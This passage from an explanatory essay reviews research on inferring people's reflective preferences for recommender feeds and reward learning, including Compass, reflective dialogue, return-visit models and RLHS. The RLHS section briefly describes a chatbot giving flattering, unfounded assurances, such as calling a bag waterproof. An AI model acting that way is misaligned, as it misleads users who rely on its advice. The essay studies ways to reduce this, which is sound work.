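Other participants had trouble saying what they wanted. One couldn't describe their sense of humor. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down, even as an instruction to software, when other people couldn't ignore the conflict. If they usually scrolled past those posts, their behavior might have shown what they wanted more candidly than their written instructions did.

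Describing a feed also takes work. Four participants put a lot of effort into their feeds and thought it was worthwhile. Five made a few changes and stopped. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people were better off with these feeds than with Bluesky's own.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to reduce the effort with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users list topics they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension asks them brief questions as they scroll. For example, if someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, it may offer to add video games to the list of topics to avoid. It then hides some videos, inserts others, and steers YouTube's algorithm by searching for, playing and liking videos in a background tab.

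The researchers recruited 15 people through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used Compass, and seven used a simpler version in which they had to open a settings page to change anything. The study lasted ten days, and each person had up to five half-hour sessions. In the Compass users' feeds, 49 percent of the videos matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20 percent for the other group. Compass users refined their lists 11.5 times on average. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the tool existed.

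These figures measure how well the feeds matched people's requests, not whether the requests were reflective preferences. People often asked for topics that had just come up in their feeds or their lives, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and they rarely mentioned compulsive use. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but both differences could be due to chance. To help with temptation, a tool like this would have to keep out what people ask not to see, and the study found no reliable difference in how well the feeds did that.

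Compass also changes the behavioral log, because YouTube's records now include videos that software played and liked in a person's name. Those likes may reflect the person's considered wishes better than their own clicks do, but a program that counted every video as watched by the person would be wrong about how they spend their time.

### Talking it over with a language model

People may not have a ready answer when a question is new to them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to help participants think before a system learned from their answers. In the first of two studies, 21 people at a Canadian university watched a blue character pick apples in a small simulated world divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different character. Participants had to teach the system what they considered respectful behavior.

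Each participant watched a few clips, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and explained whether the character had acted respectfully. The language model then guessed what these judgments were based on and suggested other things to consider. In an example from an earlier paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the model guesses that the user cares about whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether the character helps pick up garbage or steals apples. Participants responded to the guess and the suggestions, and could revise their earlier explanations. The system then asked about a clip it was unsure how to judge. Finally, the language model used the whole conversation to judge new clips.

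In the second study, nine people used the same method to say what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The researchers compared the system's judgments with labels participants gave after the conversation. Guessing would score about 50 percent in either study.

| Method | Respectful behavior | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations of examples, without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
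| Small neural network trained on 30 labels per person | 59% | 79% |

The system with the dialogue did better than the same kind of system without it, though the second result is uncertain because the study had nine people. But in the car study, a small network that learned only from labels did much better than either. Labeling was also quicker for the participants. They spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue and 12 minutes labeling 50 cases, so 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes. The dialogue might do better with current language models, which are far stronger than the GPT-3.5 model used here.

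The dialogue may also create part of the preference it is meant to find. Several participants changed their idea of respect after reading the model's suggestions, and only then labeled the test cases. A system that persuaded someone to care about garbage would therefore get credit for predicting that they cared about it. The system without the dialogue would be at a disadvantage because it would rely on explanations the person no longer fully agreed with.

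A suggestion can legitimately change someone's mind by pointing out something they would have wanted to consider. Blair and colleagues start from the view that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations, so people may not have had a settled idea of respect to find. But if the result depends on which suggestions the model happens to make, it partly reflects the model rather than the person. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people the suggestion about garbage and others the one about stealing, then asking everyone to label the same clips a week later. If the two groups still disagreed, the suggestions would have caused some of the difference.

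The participants had no reason to feel tempted by anything the blue character did. Researchers would have to try such a conversation on something like snacks or late-night videos to find out whether it helps with impulses. The doubts about reflection, such as people's tendency to favor reasons that are easy to put into words, would also apply there.

### Who comes back next week?

Some researchers prefer to keep learning from behavior but choose more carefully which behavior to trust. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose looking at whether and when people return to a service. They assume a session that appealed only to impulse may bring someone back soon but has no lasting effect, while a useful session keeps bringing them back for longer.

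Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. If s is the time since an earlier visit, the expected rate of new visits is

μ + the sum over earlier visits of (α₁β₁e<sup>−β₁s</sup> + α₂β₂e<sup>−β₂s</sup>).

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse on the visit rate, and the second is the effect of usefulness. Each α is the average number of extra visits that a session directly causes, and depends on what the person saw. Each β determines how quickly the effect fades, and the model assumes that β₁ is larger than β₂.

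Suppose a session of moreish videos and a session of useful ones each cause 0.4 extra visits on average, so counting visits doesn't distinguish them. With β₁ = 2 per day, the moreish session causes about 0.35 extra visits within a day and almost none after a week. With β₂ = 0.1 per day, the useful session causes only about 0.04 extra visits within a day, but 0.2 after more than a week.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the effects of impulse and benefit can be estimated separately from when someone visited and what they saw. In simulations, recommending items by their estimated usefulness served people much better than maximizing engagement. They tested the method only on artificial data, so the results don't establish that impulses fade faster than benefits in real people.

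Habit is the obvious problem. Someone may open an app at eleven every night regardless of what it showed them before. The model would count those visits as part of μ, so they wouldn't affect its estimate of the content's usefulness. But if each moreish session strengthens the habit a little, and the effect lasts for months, the model will count that effect as usefulness, as it does any lasting effect. Addiction can also keep people coming back for a long time, as with Ruth, who has been going back to cigarettes for 15 years. Agarwal and colleagues include two terms in their model because people can return on impulse, but they leave out long-term addiction.

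Return visits can also understate how much people value something. A video that shows someone how to fix a tap may be the most useful thing they watch all year but give them no reason to come back.

### An anchor for the clicks

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use one deliberate action to interpret all the others. They worked with data from millions of users of Twitter, which had a "See less often" button. They assume that a person who clicks it on a tweet almost certainly didn't value that tweet. Their model uses this action as an "anchor" to estimate how likely people are to value a tweet given everything else they did with it.

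As a simplified example, suppose people click "See less often" on 1 percent of all tweets, and never on a tweet they value. If half of all tweets are unwanted, people must click the button on 2 percent of the unwanted ones. Now suppose they click it on 1.2 percent of the tweets they reply to and 0.4 percent of the tweets they retweet. If people are equally likely to click the button on any unwanted tweet, then 60 percent of the tweets they reply to are unwanted (1.2 divided by 2), but only 20 percent of the ones they retweet. A retweet is therefore much better evidence of value than a reply.

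The assumption that half of all tweets are unwanted is a guess, but changing it would mostly rescale the results without changing their order. The full model also allows for the possibility that people use the button more after some actions than others. To estimate this difference, Milli and colleagues compare random recommendations with ones that Twitter's algorithm chose, assuming that the algorithm's were more valuable. They call this a rough heuristic, because an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

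On Twitter, the model ranked a retweet as the strongest sign of value, then a reply, then a click. This fits the later study of X, in which people's reposts matched their values fairly well and their replies hardly did. The model also didn't require a designer to choose the weight of each action by hand.

Temptation could still bias this method. People may rarely click "See less often" on videos they can't resist, even if they later wish they hadn't watched them. Suppose people regret watching every tweet of a certain kind, but click the button on only 0.5 percent of them because they are busy watching. The simplified calculation would then give the wrong result that people value 75 percent of these tweets. An anchor therefore works less well for content people regret later than for content they dislike when they see it.

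Limits that people set in advance come closer to capturing that regret, because people choose them before the temptation arrives. El Malki and colleagues describe an earlier tool, MyTime, that let people limit their time on apps they considered a poor use of it. Use of those apps fell by 21 percent, while use of the apps they considered worthwhile didn't change. If people had simply disliked using their phones, they would presumably have used both kinds of app less.

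This kind of limit is evidence of how someone feels about an app as a whole, but not about the particular content in it. Someone who allows themselves 20 minutes of videos a day may love the cooking videos and regret the rest. The absence of a limit is not reliable evidence of anything. The naive gym member in Skalse and Abate's example would see no need for a limit, but would benefit from one more than the sophisticated person who never joins.

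### Rating advice after it has gone wrong

When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, they usually don't yet know how its advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulation of what happens next before they rate the answer. Suppose a shopping assistant assures a customer that a bag is waterproof without knowing whether it is. A customer who rates the answer immediately may rate it highly. An evaluator who first reads a simulation in which the bag leaks and ruins a laptop will probably rate it lower, so training on that rating gives the model less reward for unfounded assurances.

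The method otherwise resembles ordinary training on ratings. In simulations of three tasks with an AI consultant, and in experiments with people, the method served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. There was some evidence that what a model learned from one task carried over to others.

This is encouraging, though most of the benefit probably comes from reducing ignorance rather than impulse, since a rater couldn't learn that the bag leaks just by being more patient. The flattered owner of a flawed business plan could be acting from ignorance or impulse, and seeing the business fail might help with both.

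A simulated outcome is only as reliable as the simulation, though. Predicting that a bag will leak is fairly easy, but predicting whether someone will be glad in ten years that they left a job is much harder. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss how events unfold over a long, complicated process. Reading about a consequence is also different from living with it. A simulation of her own lung disease might frighten Ruth for a week without changing what she chooses at eleven on a Monday.

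People can judge badly in hindsight too. If a sensible investment loses money, a rater who sees only the loss may penalize good advice. It would be fairer to show raters several possible outcomes with their probabilities, but these would take longer to read.

### Training people to answer the way the model expects

All the methods so far are ways to find better evidence about the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to make the person's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions. In their experiments, people watch two short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid and choose the better one. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50.

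Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal and each clip lasts three moves. In one clip it picks up a coin but ends up six moves away. In the other it heads straight for the goal and ends up two moves away. The first clip earns −2 points and the second −3, so an algorithm that assumes people compare the points earned predicts that they will choose the first. But a person may judge the driving instead. With the best possible driving from there on, the first vehicle finishes with 42 points and the second with 45, so the second drove better. If someone chooses the second clip for this reason, the algorithm may infer that coins are bad.

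| What people compare | Clip with the coin | Clip heading for the goal | How often the Boltzmann rule predicts the coin clip (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the clip | −2 | −3 | 73% |
| Points lost through poor driving | 3 | 0 | 5% |

The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use the comparison that the algorithm assumes. They showed one group the relevant numbers for each clip, trained another group to make the comparison themselves, and changed only the wording of the question for a third. The first two methods brought people's choices close to whichever model the researchers were aiming for. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, people had to apply their training to an unfamiliar task, and their choices didn't conform at all to one of the models, perhaps because applying it was too tiring.

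Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. That description is reasonable for the vehicle game, because the researchers set the points and could check whether the algorithm recovered them. Their approach is like telling dog show judges whether to score obedience or looks. Without that instruction, the scores would mix the two, and nobody could tell what a high score meant.

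Training people to answer the way a model assumes they do is harder to defend when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a designer's model assumes that the value of an evening is the sum of its enjoyable moments, and the designer trains people to compare evenings by adding up those moments. Someone who enjoyed every video they watched but thinks the evening was a waste would learn to leave that judgment out. Their answers would become more consistent and easier to predict, but the system would lose its best evidence of what they want on reflection.

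A better fit also isn't evidence for the model if people have learned to give the answers it predicts. One safeguard would be to ask people afterward to say in their own words whether they agree with the system's conclusions. If trained raters give consistent answers but reject the resulting recommendations, the training has probably changed more than how they express themselves.

Even without training, raters sometimes answer a different question from the one a designer has in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed their answers when they thought an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it better norms. Those answers may be sincere, but they are about how a machine should behave.

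### Matching the evidence to the mistake

A designer who knows what kind of mistake a system is making can choose evidence that corrects it, at a cost:

| Evidence | Mistake it can correct | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and written requests | Treating a reaction as a request for more | People give answers that sound good, or can't describe what they want |
| Reflective dialogue | Treating a first answer as a considered one | The suggestions shape the answer |
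| Return visits | Treating a long session as a useful one | Habits last, and useful things may be needed only once |
| "See less often" | Treating replies and retweets as equally good signs | People may not use it on things that tempt them |
| Self-set limits | Treating time spent as approval | People who don't foresee temptation set no limit |
| Ratings with hindsight | Rewarding advice that only sounds good | The predicted outcome may be wrong |
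| Training raters | Misunderstanding what raters are comparing | People learn to ignore what the model leaves out |

The methods that involve the most thought have so far been tried with very few people. *Bonsai* and *Compass* each had 15 participants, the news-feed study analyzed interviews with 20 people, and the two dialogue studies had 30 between them, mostly students, academics or other young adults. These people had also agreed to spend time thinking about their preferences, which someone who opens an app because they are exhausted may not do. Relying only on willing participants could therefore overrepresent reflective people, much as logs overrepresent impulsive moments. The anchor method can use data from millions of people who never volunteered, but it relies more on assumptions about what their clicks mean.

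A practical compromise would be to collect expensive evidence from a small random sample of users and use it to check how a system interprets everyone else's behavior. A video service could ask a few thousand people which of yesterday's videos they were glad they had watched. If its behavioral model estimated this accurately for most videos but much too high for celebrity gossip, the service would know where the model was wrong. It would have to pay people enough that busy and tired users answered too.

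The designer would still influence the result by choosing the question. People will sometimes answer "Were you glad you watched this?" and "Was this a good use of your time?" differently for the same video. Asking both would at least show which conclusions depend on the wording.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they don't share a weakness. Suppose Ruth says in a survey that she wants to quit smoking, blocks cigarettes in her shopping app, and is still glad of the block a month later. Together, these seem like strong evidence that she wants to quit. But if her sister sits beside her during the survey, suggests the block, and asks every week how it is going, all three could reflect what her sister wants.
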